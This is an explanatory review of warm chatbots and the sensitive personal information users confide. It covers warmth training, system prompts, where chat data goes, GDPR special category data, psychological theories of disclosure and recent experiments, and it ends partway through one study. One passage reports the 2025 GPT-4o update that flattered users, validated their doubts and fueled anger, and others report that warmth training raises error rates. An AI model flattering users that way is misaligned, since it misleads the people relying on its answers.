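# Warm conversational AI and the sensitive personal information users volunteer

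## What warm chatbots are and how a private remark becomes data

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Warm behavior is a chatbot's display of understanding, care, validation or friendship, whatever the system is like inside. For example, a chatbot might express sympathy about a bad week, tell users that their feelings make sense, or write to them the way a close friend might.

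Many people now tell these programs things they would otherwise tell a friend, a doctor or nobody. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described "deeply personal advice" as a use it had seen less of even a year before. Unlike a remark to a friend, which usually stays in the friend's memory, a remark to a chatbot normally reaches a company's computers as text that the company can copy, search and combine with other records.

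### The model and the product around it

Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a huge amount of text and then writes by repeatedly adding a likely next fragment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled manner of speaking. Developers then refine it for a use such as conversation, a stage called post-training.

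Bengio and colleagues also distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

A model's weights do not ordinarily change while somebody chats with it, so the conversation leaves no trace in the model itself. If a chatbot opens next week's conversation by asking how the job hunt is going, the system around the model has saved something and fed it back in. What happens to a private remark therefore depends mostly on that system and the company that runs it.

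### How a chatbot comes to sound warm

Much of a chatbot's tone comes from post-training, particularly training on human preferences. Developers collect people's judgments of the model's answers, then reward the answers people prefer and penalize the ones they don't. OpenAI describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses with a set of reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, while others measure whether users like it. If people tend to rate kind answers above curt ones, this procedure will produce kinder answers even if nobody at the company told the model to be kind.

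In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, whose training had included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts and fueling their anger. Small-scale tests had suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user ratings can favor agreeable answers, but it did not isolate how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy differs from warmth, since a kind answer can still disagree, but the episode makes it plausible that favoring what is popular with users can change a model's manner in ways nobody chose.

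Developers can also deliberately train models to be warm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as how far its outputs lead people to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. They took real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, more "we", more informal language and more validation, while trying to keep the content the same. Then they trained five models on the rewritten replies. Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data, then leveled off, and human raters agreed that the new outputs were warmer. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a dataset of 3,667 replies, small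 enough for a small firm to assemble without much trouble.

A quicker method is to tell the model how to behave in a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains in *System prompts* that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps use one at the start of every conversation, partly to encourage certain behaviors. A system prompt can set a persona, a consistent character with its own way of talking, and a company can change the prompt in hours. To tone down its flattering update, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, before the slower work of restoring the old model.

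Instructions may change a model less than training does. In the 2025 version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues told two models, with no extra training, to write as if they were the user's closest and most supportive friend. The models made more factual errors, as the warmth-trained ones had, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. This is only suggestive, because the comparison concerns errors rather than how warm the text sounded.

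ChatGPT users have been able to adjust its warmth since December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists the settings as More, Default and Less, and illustrates them with a request for job interview tips. On More, the sample reply opens with "You've got this" and mentions practicing out loud and showing curiosity. On Less, it lists company research, practiced responses and relevant examples. The page describes the lower setting as more neutral in tone, with the same length and completeness. If the setting works as described, a researcher could vary a reply's warmth without changing the help it gives.

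Some companies sell companion apps, which are chatbot products marketed mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five widely used companion apps, cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Customers can choose the companion's gender, age and background story, and some apps add synthetic voices, generated pictures or video calls. The makers use the same training and the same kind of instructions as other chatbots, but build a product around them that gives people reasons to come back and talk about themselves.

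### Assistants, companions and mental health bots

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, draft text and write code, and they comfort people while doing so. Companion apps such as Replika mainly offer company. Mental health bots offer help with stress, low mood or a diagnosed condition.

General assistants and AI companions overlap. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, observes that assistants can become emotionally meaningful to their users and that companions also give practical information. The two increasingly run on the same software, so a companion's purpose and configuration set it apart. Someone who starts by asking an assistant to fix a résumé may be telling it about a divorce twenty minutes later in the same app.

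People also draw the line in different places. In slides for an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), titled *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association (APA) sorted consumer chatbots by whether their makers make medical claims. A bot whose maker claims that it can diagnose, treat or cure a disorder must pass FDA review, and in November 2025 Wright knew of no AI chatbot that had. Bots whose makers promise only help with stress or well-being don't need that review. Wright also grouped Character AI, where people chat with invented characters, with ChatGPT, because neither maker claims that its bot treats anybody. In August 2026 the FDA was still asking for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

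California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, defines them by function. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and voice-activated speakers. Under that wording, a general assistant with a good memory could well count as a companion, however its maker advertises it.

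Wright notes that wellness apps sold directly to consumers are not subject to HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records. The "wellness" label can mislead users, who might reasonably suppose that such an app must protect what they confide the way a clinic must.

### Self-disclosure and sensitive information

Self-disclosure means telling someone something about oneself. Psychologists describe it by its breadth (how many topics it covers) and its depth (how private those topics are). These terms come from social penetration theory, which seeks to explain how relationships grow closer. People also tend to respond to someone's disclosure with one of their own, which is called reciprocity. A chatbot can easily produce a sentence that sounds like a disclosure, though it has no private life to reveal.

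Here is a message of the kind at issue. It is invented, and no real user wrote it:

> "I've had panic attacks since I lost my job, and I'm two months behind on rent."

The remark is one sentence long and covers health, work and money. Most people would call all of it sensitive information, meaning details about health, money, sex, relationships or legal status that could harm a person if somebody misused them. An insurer, employer or landlord could use it in ways the user wouldn't want.

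Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives extra protection to a closed list of data types known as special category data. It covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The United Kingdom's version of the regulation has the same list, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, explains in *What is special category data?*.

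Financial information is not on the list of special category data. The ICO accepts that financial details may be sensitive but reasons that they do not raise the same fundamental issues. The list exists to protect things like freedom of thought, bodily integrity and freedom from discrimination. The panic attacks in the invented message are therefore special category data, because health includes mental health, but the lost job and the unpaid rent are not. It can seem strange to users that a broken leg gets extra protection when a looming eviction does not. The arrears are still personal data, which a company must handle fairly, but it does not need the additional legal justification that Article 9 requires.

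Information can also be inferred, meaning that somebody works it out from what a person wrote. If the user had mentioned only the job and the rent, a company might still guess at anxiety or depression. Under the ICO's guidance, whether this counts as processing special category data depends on the company's purpose. It does if the company sets out to infer someone's health, or intends to treat them differently because of such an inference, however unsure it is of the guess. It generally does not if the company merely stores a sentence from which someone could make the same guess.

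### Where the message can go

The user sees only the reply. The message can also go to at least seven other places, and which ones it reaches depends on the product, the settings and the country.

- **The reply.** The model processes the sentence and writes an answer. Distress in a message can affect the quality of what comes back. On factual questions with no personal remarks attached, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised error rates by about 7 percentage points. When the question came with an expression of sadness, the gap between warm and original models was about 12 points.
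- **The stored log.** The company may keep a copy of the conversation for a set time, its retention period, which can outlast the user's own decision to delete the chat.
- **The memory feature.** This function stores facts from past conversations for use in later ones. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as a way to make the chatbot more useful and consistent. Here it might save "unemployed" and "has panic attacks".
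- **Human reviewers.** Employees or contractors may read the exchange to check quality or to look for signs of danger.
- **Training data.** A developer may use the exchange as material for a later model.
- **Third-party trackers.** A tracker is code from another company, placed on a site or in an app, that reports what users do there. It may report anything from the bare fact of a visit to parts of the text.
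- **Ad selection.** Contextual advertising would choose an ad from the current conversation, perhaps for a short-term loan. Profile-based advertising would add the rent arrears to a record that the company builds up over time.
- **A court.** A judge may order the company to hand over its logs, in a case that might have nothing to do with the person who typed the message.

In its *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), the APA warns that companies' policies on using, storing and selling such data are often unclear, and that recorded disclosures are open to breaches and commercial profiling. The advisory covers chatbots and wellness apps in general and does not establish which companies send which data to whom. Practices could differ widely between products.

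### Two questions to keep apart

Psychology experiments can show whether warm behavior makes people disclose more than they otherwise would. Whether companies handle what people disclose safely is a separate question about storage, contracts, business models and law, and it would arise even if no chatbot were warm.

Encouraging people to share secrets and passing those secrets on are separate problems. A warm companion chatbot that runs entirely on its owner's laptop and sends nothing out might elicit many secrets with little risk to privacy. A curt benefits assistant might ask for income and diagnoses because the form requires them, then send both to an advertising firm. Making that assistant less friendly would not help the user.

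On handling, the APA advisory warns about recording and profiling, which concern cold chatbots as much as warm ones. On psychology, it asserts that the illusion of a human connection can make users more likely to disclose sensitive information. Its example is that 33% of teenagers would rather discuss something serious with an AI companion than with a person, but supporting the claim would take a comparison between warm and cool chatbots. The advisory also notes that people may feel more privacy and less stigma when they confide in an AI, which could explain the preference without warmth. Teenagers' reasons for using AI companions, in a Common Sense Media survey that Wright cites, are consistent with this explanation: 17% named constant availability, 14% the absence of judgment, and 12% the chance to share things they would not tell friends or family. A plain-spoken chatbot would offer much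 of that too.

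## Why people open up to an attentive listener, human or machine

Most research on confiding in machines starts from theories that psychologists developed for friendships and marriages. These theories explain why people open up to a good listener, but they don't establish how much of that explanation applies when the listener is a program.

### How people come to confide in each other

In their social penetration theory, published in 1973, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor compared a person to an onion. The outer layers are things almost anybody may know, such as a job or a favorite film, and the inner layers are fears, beliefs and regrets. Breadth normally grows before depth, so new acquaintances talk about many harmless subjects before they go far into any of them.

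Altman and Taylor divided the process into four stages. In the orientation stage, people make small talk. In the exploratory affective stage, they try out opinions on moderately personal subjects, and many friendships never go past it. In the affective stage, they discuss private matters and occasionally argue. By the stable stage, each person can usually predict how the other will feel. People move through the early stages quickly and the later ones slowly.

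This movement happens because people keep weighing the rewards of a relationship against its drawbacks. Someone who mentions a money worry is likely to say more next time if they get sympathy or useful advice, but will probably return to small talk if they get a raised eyebrow. If the drawbacks keep outweighing the rewards, the partners withdraw and talk about fewer and less private things. Withdrawal limits what each person learns about the other from then on, but they keep what they already know.

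People sometimes tell a stranger on a train what they hide from their friends, perhaps because the stranger's opinion has no consequences and the two will never meet again. A chatbot is a little like that stranger, since it has no ties to the user's family or coworkers. But the user can return to it every evening, and a memory feature may have stored what they said.

Reciprocity accounts for much of what people reveal early in a relationship, when they tend to answer a disclosure with one that is about as private. Researchers disagree about whether typing helps. In *From Perception to Behavior*, Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock proposed that people read an opening disclosure as more intimate when it arrives as text than when they hear it face to face, and so answer with something more intimate. In *Not such fast friends?*, a study of 286 pairs of strangers, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025)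 started from the concern that texting gives people too few ways to show they are listening.

In 1988, Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver shifted attention from what a speaker discloses to how the listener responds. They proposed that intimacy grows when the speaker feels understood, accepted and cared for. Two people could exchange secrets without growing closer if both responded badly. The theory extends easily to machines because it depends on what the speaker believes about the listener, and warm behavior consists largely of signs that encourage those beliefs.

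Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management, first set out in 1991, concerns what happens to a secret after someone shares it. Petronio argued that people regard private information as their own property and set rules about who may know it. These rules vary with culture, circumstances, motives, and the risks and benefits people expect. Anyone who hears the secret becomes a co-owner, and the original owner expects them to follow the rules. Conflict arises when they don't. For example, a man might let his daughter know that he still smokes but tell his doctor that he has quit. If she tells the doctor the truth, she breaks his rule about who may know.

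Someone who chooses to confide in one chatbot may give the information several co-owners without negotiating with any of them. Some of the information may also belong to someone else. For example, a user who asks how to live with a husband's drinking discloses his health as well as their own unhappiness.

### ELIZA and the feeling of being heard

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built one of the first chatbots in the mid-1960s. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how little the program did. It scanned a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence around one of them according to a template, and put the pieces back together as a reply. It could turn any sentence of the form "I am X" into "How long have you been X". If it found no keyword, it used a stock remark or returned to something the user had said earlier.

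Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum observed that this assumption comes from the speaker and helps them keep a "sense of being heard and understood". The program also had a rule for expressing sympathy. In his sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, and the program replies that it is sorry to hear it.

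People confided in ELIZA, the chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum created. In a recording broadcast by the radio program 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary typed two or three exchanges and then asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* adds that she had watched him build the program over many months. According to the same article, other users still felt a sense of intimacy with the program after he explained that it understood nothing.

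These are Weizenbaum's recollections, with no count of users and no comparison group. The secretary may have asked him to leave simply because she was about to type something private and he was reading over her shoulder. This is a simpler explanation than the usual one, that she had fallen for the machine. In one later retelling, she was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs of every conversation. If that happened, she had a clear rule about who could know what she typed, and nobody had told her that he could read it.

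Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, suggested on *99% Invisible* that people open up because they see the machine as nonjudgmental. Weizenbaum put more weight on the feeling of being understood. Later researchers tested versions of both ideas.

### The machine as a social partner

One explanation, which might be called social, is that people confide in a machine for the same reasons they confide in a person. Reeves and Nass (1996) describe a new computer owner who grins and says hello back when an animated dog in his software greets him. They argued that people respond to media this way out of habit, without deciding that the computer is a person. Schechtman et al. describe Reeves and Nass's method as taking a robust finding from social psychology and repeating the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people. Reeves and Nass reported that they had replicated findings on politeness,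 group loyalty and self-disclosure, among other behaviors.

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000), the best-known test of self-disclosure, examined how reciprocity and sequence affect whether consumers reveal intimate information to a computer. A computer reciprocates by revealing something about itself, such as admitting that it sometimes crashes for no obvious reason before asking what the user feels guilty about. The sequence can build from easy questions to intimate ones or start with the intimate ones. Both factors affected how likely people were to reveal intimate information, in line with social penetration theory. A second experiment provided evidence that an intimate exchange can also influence how consumers behave in later interactions, and this drew marketers' interest.

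Neither factor requires warmth. A computer can disclose its own crashes in a flat tone, and a plainly worded benefits form can start with a name and end with a diagnosis. Moon's results therefore show that people follow some rules of human conversation with a machine that displays little affection. They support the social explanation but don't establish that people would disclose more to a kinder machine.

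The strength of these habits is also in doubt. Schechtman et al. questioned whether people treat computers as they treat people. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, again found that a human-sounding writing style made a chatbot seem more like a social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original. People may respond less to such cues as they get used to them. However, Monti et al. (2026) argue that the strongly human-like design of today's companion apps may increase the impression that the chatbot reciprocates. An experiment in which the computer disclosed only that it crashed did not test this effect.

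### The machine as a listener that cannot judge

The rival no-judgment explanation is that people open up to a machine because they don't expect it to judge them. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled earlier studies and found that people disclosed more on computer forms than in traditional formats, especially about things that were illegal, unethical or stigmatized. A form has little warmth, but they suggested that it gives people an illusion of privacy and a sense that nobody can criticize them.

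*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a human interviewer's physical presence from the prospect of immediate judgment and from rapport, the sense that a conversation is flowing well. It cites work in which people answered a face-to-face interviewer's questions on paper and sealed the answers in an envelope. They were more honest that way even though the interviewer was still there and someone would read the answers later, apparently because they avoided being judged on the spot.

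In their own experiment, the researchers used a virtual human, an animated woman on a screen who talked with each participant about sleep, mood and other symptoms. She nodded, smiled and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that". The researchers recruited 239 people through Craigslist. They told some that the character was fully automated and others that a colleague in another room was watching, listening and choosing her replies. They told everyone that the system preserved their anonymity. In both groups, a human operator actually controlled the character in some sessions and software controlled her in the rest.

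Participants who believed they were talking to a machine reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a human was operating it (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good (56.3 against 59.8). Whether an operator was actually there made no difference to either score. Some participants who had heard about the operator complained afterward, and one said they "would have said a lot more stuff" otherwise.

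The effect was modest. Gratch and colleagues reported a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but it comes to about half that when calculated from their own averages and standard errors. The result for impression management barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also excluded at least 94 of the 239 recruits from the analysis, some because they had failed a check on whether they believed what they had been told. Dropping such people after random assignment can make the two groups less comparable.

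Fear of judgment is also different from disclosure, and this version of the study relied on questionnaires. Lucas and Gratch also published a journal version with more direct measures, apparently using the same recruits. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies, in *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* (2025), reports that when participants believed the character was automated, human coders judged them more willing to disclose and facial-expression software detected more sadness. The institute is describing its own laboratory's work, but these measures don't depend on self-reports.

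The character was equally sympathetic in both groups, so the experiment can show how believing that a human is listening affected participants, but not how they would have responded to a colder character.

### What each explanation predicts about warmth

If the social explanation is right, making a chatbot warmer and changing nothing else should lead people to disclose more. Kind replies make speaking more rewarding and help users feel understood, and personal remarks from the chatbot prompt users to share something personal in return. The effect should build over repeated conversations, as it does between friends.

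Under the no-judgment explanation, people talk freely because nobody is there, so extra warmth should add little. It could even make people more guarded, because a chatbot that seems more like a person may also seem more capable of thinking badly of the user. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which people talking to an animated character became more concerned with looking good over time, while people using a text-based system became less concerned. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) describes an experiment in which people were more likely to admit shame to a voice with no body than to an animated character or a human interviewer.

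Remarks like "Lots of people feel that way" should encourage users to open up under either explanation, because they are kind and also reassure users that they won't be criticized. If users disclose more to a chatbot that makes many such remarks, that result alone can't show which explanation is right. A better experiment would vary acceptance and friendliness separately, with one chatbot that is neutral but explicitly accepting and another that is chatty and affectionate but doesn't mention judgment.

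*Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (Kang, 2010) concluded that socially anxious people can disclose more to virtual humans than to human interviewers. This fits well with the explanation that people open up when they don't expect to be judged, because anxious people have the most to gain from escaping judgment. But the virtual humans in the study gave encouraging nonverbal feedback, so rapport may have contributed too.

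*Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to separating rapport from anonymity. Service members back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on an anonymous version of the military's health checklist. Neither format put their answers on their service records, so anonymity alone can't explain the gap. Rapport might explain it, but so might talking instead of ticking boxes. In a second, larger sample, the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

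People sometimes open up more when they believe the listener is human. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, participants had two short open-ended chats with chatbots, one of which they wrongly believed to be human. They opened up more to the supposed human, though PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes the effects as modest. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI-written answers made people feel closer than human-written ones did, but only when people thought a human had written them. This was apparently because the AI-written answers revealed more.

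The subject of the conversation may explain some of the conflict. People have little to be ashamed of in a casual chat, so they lose little by talking to a human and may enjoy it more. An interview about psychiatric symptoms could embarrass them much more. If so, friendliness should matter most for ordinary personal talk, and the absence of judgment most for secrets that could do real damage. This is a guess, because no single experiment here compares the two kinds of conversation directly.

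### A small privacy calculation

Both explanations fit into a simple model, which researchers often call the privacy calculus. A person discloses something when the benefit they expect is greater than the harm they expect:

B > p × L

B is the benefit of speaking, such as comfort or useful advice. L is the loss if the disclosure leads to harm, and p is how likely the person thinks the harm is. All amounts use the same scale, such as money or a rough score.

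Suppose the benefit of speaking is B = 5 and the possible loss is L = 100. A person who puts the probability of that loss at p = 0.10 has an expected loss of 10, which is more than the benefit, so they stay silent. If a friendly conversation makes the chatbot feel safe and their estimate falls to 0.02, the expected loss drops to 2 and they speak. The tipping point is p = 0.05, so a fairly small change in feeling can be enough.

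The company's storage, staff and business partners have not changed, so if the true probability was 0.10, it is still 0.10. The person expects to come out 3 ahead but will, on average, come out 5 behind. The 2014 experiment produced a similar gap between belief and reality. Some participants believed they were talking only to software while a human operator was running the character, and they were no more afraid than people who really were talking to software.

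But the arithmetic doesn't prove that reassurance is harmful. If the true probability was 0.02, the silent person was too cautious and gave up a benefit, and the friendly chatbot corrected the mistake. Which case applies depends on what the company does with conversations.

Warmth could also raise B, because a sympathetic reply is worth more than a cold one. With B at 12, the person speaks even when they put the risk at 0.10, and nobody has misled them. Warmth could also lower the loss they imagine. Somebody who hears that debt is common and nothing to be ashamed of might cut L from 100 to 40, which brings the expected loss down to 4 at the same risk. That may be reasonable if they mainly feared shame, but it is a mistake if they should have feared a landlord finding out, because the landlord won't care how common debt is.

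The terms p and L combine two different harms. One is the listener's contempt, which a user has good reason to worry about less with a chatbot than with a colleague. The other is harm from whoever sees the text later. A kind tone gives the user no information about this second harm, but a person who stops worrying about contempt may stop worrying about it too.

The model has serious weak points. People cannot estimate the odds of uses that they have never heard of or that don't exist yet. Losses also can't simply be added together, because two remarks that are harmless separately may reveal an illness or a pregnancy when somebody combines them. A chat window doesn't remind users of later uses, though people do seem to take such uses into account when they can see them. For example, service members report fewer symptoms on the official military form, which goes on their records, than on an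 anonymous one.

Another difficulty is habit, since few people weigh the risks and benefits before each message. Somebody who talks to a chatbot every night may have weighed them only once, months earlier, when asking about a recipe. Warmth could then increase disclosure by bringing people back more often, even if it didn't change what they said in any one conversation.

Some users may also disclose out of resignation. A user who believes that companies already know everything may see no extra loss in telling them one more thing, and may talk freely while distrusting the company completely. Free disclosure is therefore poor evidence that somebody feels safe. Researchers can fit this case into the model by counting only the additional loss, but they could then fit almost any behavior by choosing values of B, p and L afterward. To test the model properly, they would have to ask people how likely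 they think harm is before and after a warm conversation, and check whether the people whose estimates fell said more.

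## Experiments on whether a warmer chatbot draws out more

Experiments suggest that a warmer manner makes people slightly more comfortable opening up to a chatbot. The evidence that they share more sensitive information is weaker, and a formal or forgetful chatbot sometimes draws out just as much. The findings are hard to interpret partly because researchers use "disclosure" for quite different measurements.

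### Four measures of disclosure

Stated intention, meaning what people say they would be willing to tell a chatbot, is the easiest thing to measure. It is a poor predictor of behavior, since someone who says they would never discuss their debts with a chatbot may still do it when the rent is due. Self-report is a better measure. People describe a real conversation afterward and rate how open they were or how comfortable they felt.

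Word counts measure what people did, but they are a poor guide to how much private information a message contains. The invented message about panic attacks and unpaid rent has 16 words, and a user could easily write 60 about a soup recipe. Coded depth is a better measure. Judges, or more recently a language model, read what people wrote and score how much it reveals, often with separate scores for information, thoughts and feelings.

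Even coded depth doesn't measure how much harm a remark could do. "I felt so alone at my sister's wedding" would probably score high for feelings but be of little use to an insurer, while "I take lithium" expresses no feeling and could be very useful to one. A chatbot that draws out more emotion therefore doesn't necessarily draw out more facts that could harm the user.

### What users intend and remember

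Niu, Mazhar and colleagues surveyed 1,034 users of generative AI in China for *Decoding User Disclosure Intentions in Generative AI* (2026). Users who saw these systems as more empathetic reported stronger intentions to share personal information with them. Trust, which favored disclosure, and privacy concerns, which discouraged it, both played a part in this link. But the study did not vary how empathetic a chatbot was, so the correlation could also arise because people who already confide in chatbots come to see them as empathetic.

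Interviews can at least show how users themselves connect a chatbot's warmth with what they disclose. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 adults in the United States, recruited online in the summer of 2025. They advertised the study as being about empathy and did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it. All 21 used ChatGPT, and about half used a chatbot at least once a day.

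The interviewers first asked people what empathy meant to them, and their answers had five components:

- **Understanding** means grasping another person's thoughts, situation or emotions accurately. People inferred it when a chatbot brought up details they had mentioned before or asked a perceptive follow-up question.
- **Resonating** means having feelings that match the other person's.
- **Caring** means being genuinely concerned about them.
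- **Expressing** means showing empathy outwardly, through encouragement, validation or a tone free of judgment.
- **Helping** means doing something to improve the situation, such as giving practical advice or disagreeing when the other person is wrong.

Most of the interviewees thought that chatbots cannot resonate or care, and almost all described AI empathy as a programmed imitation. Almost all (defined in the paper as 75 to 99 percent, so 16 to 20 people) also said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. Some had told chatbots about grief and trauma. They linked their openness to understanding and expressing, which they believed a chatbot could do without caring about them. Because such users already know that a chatbot has no feelings, a warning saying so might do little to make them more careful.

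For some people, the chatbot's lack of real feeling made it easier to open up. One man said he could tell ChatGPT more because it had no genuine empathy and he wouldn't feel embarrassed in front of a computer program, which fits the no-judgment explanation. The social explanation better fits a woman who had discussed her father's death with a chatbot and said she would be less open about trauma if the chatbot came across as fake or robotic.

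A few interviewees also took empathy as a sign of safety. One assumed that the makers of an emotional support chatbot would prioritize security, and said this would make him more likely to share personal details with it. The privacy calculus allows for this error. Most interviewees took no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations.

When a chatbot failed at a task and responded to the user's irritation with empathy instead of fixing the problem, a few people felt manipulated, and one said this made her less open.

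These interviews can't establish how much difference empathy makes, mainly because Cao and colleagues accepted only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, and all 21 had used chatbots for therapy or companionship. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 100 users perceive empathy and 27 of those 30 come to share more over time. Interviewing only those 30 would show that 90 percent came to share more. But if 63 of the other 70 also came to share more, out of habit, the rate would be 90 percent in both groups and empathy wouldn't explain the increase. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed users who don't find chatbots empathetic, and they offer their findings as hypotheses for experiments to test.

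People's recollections also make it hard to tell whether a chatbot's empathy prompted a disclosure or followed it. One man described telling ChatGPT about a terrible day with a difficult client and then getting words of encouragement. Chatbots tend to sound most sympathetic just after someone has told them something sad, so people will remember empathy and disclosure together even when the empathy didn't prompt the disclosure. Experiments that randomly assign people to warmer or less warm chatbots can test whether warmth leads them to disclose more.

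### Ratings from randomized experiments

One such experiment, *Digital Confessions* (2024), varied whether its 286 participants talked with a human or a chatbot, and whether that partner showed high or low empathy. People rated their own disclosures as equally intimate with the human and the chatbot, though they felt less fear of judgment with the chatbot and trusted the human more. How anonymous people felt was the only variable that directly affected intimacy. The abstract doesn't report separate results for high and low empathy, and the study predates the current generation of chatbots. It may be most useful as evidence that less fear of judgment doesn't automatically lead people to reveal more.

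*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that directly varied a modern language model's manner. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its writing in a chosen direction. Adding more of the vector made the model more "relationship-seeking". It joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences, talked about itself and showed an interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made it cold and formal. The team built five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, and 297 people confirmed that each step up felt more relationship-seeking without making the text less coherent.

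They then assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British policy debates, and randomized whether the model had access to that person's earlier chats. Each week, people rated how comfortable they felt sharing personal information on a scale from 0 to 100.

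The relationship-seeking versions raised this rating by 2.47 points over the cold ones. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04 after correcting for testing many outcomes). It was also small, even though the cold versions were deliberately colder than the ordinary model, so the difference between an ordinary chatbot and a warm one might well be even smaller.

The manipulation had a strong effect on how people saw the AI, raising their sense that it understood them by about 10 points and moving their view of it from tool toward friend by about 14. Comfort with disclosure may have moved so little because it was already high, averaging 68 across all versions, while the other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50. People were fairly comfortable telling personal things even to a chatbot that avoided any relationship, as the no-judgment explanation predicts.

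The topic of conversation mattered more than the chatbot's manner. People who discussed emotional topics rated their comfort 6.66 points higher than those who discussed policy. The gap grew from about 4 points in the first week to about 9 in the fourth, so people may get used to confiding by doing it.

Attachment and enjoyment peaked at a moderately warm setting and fell at the most intense one, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a program gushes or claims to have lived a life. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was slightly less relationship-seeking than the setting with the strongest effects, so a company that wanted people to feel attached to its chatbot would not have to make it much warmer.

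These are all ratings of comfort, so they don't show whether people in the warm groups revealed anything that those in the cold groups kept back.

### A forgetful stranger or a familiar companion

Warm chatbots often suggest that a relationship is developing, which usually involves remembering the user. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) compared a friendly chatbot that promised to forget with one that promised to remember. They recruited 127 people in the United States for two short conversations about a day apart. For 63 of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember what they shared, and said this would help it stay free of judgment. For the other 64, it introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember them and get to know them better, and the first conversation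 stayed visible during the second.

In one conversation the chatbot asked factual questions about favorite books, sports, music and cooking. In the other it asked emotional questions about loneliness, making close friends, and losses that still hurt. Everyone answered the same questions, but half started with the factual set and the rest with the emotional set. GPT-4o wrote short acknowledgments of their answers, and the rest of the chatbot's lines came from a script.

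The results depended on the order of the questions. When the emotional questions came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion (5.96 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale). When they came second, comfort hardly differed, but people enjoyed the emotional conversation more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77) and were keener to continue talking to it.

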